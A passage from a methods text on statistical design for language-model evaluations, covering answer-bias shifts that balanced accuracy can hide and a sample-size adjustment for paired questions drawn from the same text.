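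Accuracy on a balanced test can also miss the most likely effect of a new wording, which is a shift towards one answer. If the wording makes a model answer No more often, the model gets fewer items right where the answer is Yes and more right where it is No, and these changes can cancel out. The evaluator should therefore also compare the share of affirmative answers, using the same formula with $\delta$ as the difference in that share.

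Finally, the two directions of a question share a text, so they are not independent items. *GYROval* gives the standard adjustment, which multiplies the sample size by

$$1 + \rho\,(k - 1)$$

where $k$ is the number of questions per text and $\rho$ is how strongly their results correlate. With two questions and a correlation of 0.5, the 630 becomes about 940 questions, from 470 texts. The correlation is unknown in advance, so 630 separate texts are the safer target. With the item-level results, evaluators could then fit regression models like those that Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, use to estimate how hard each item is and where the variation in scores comes from.
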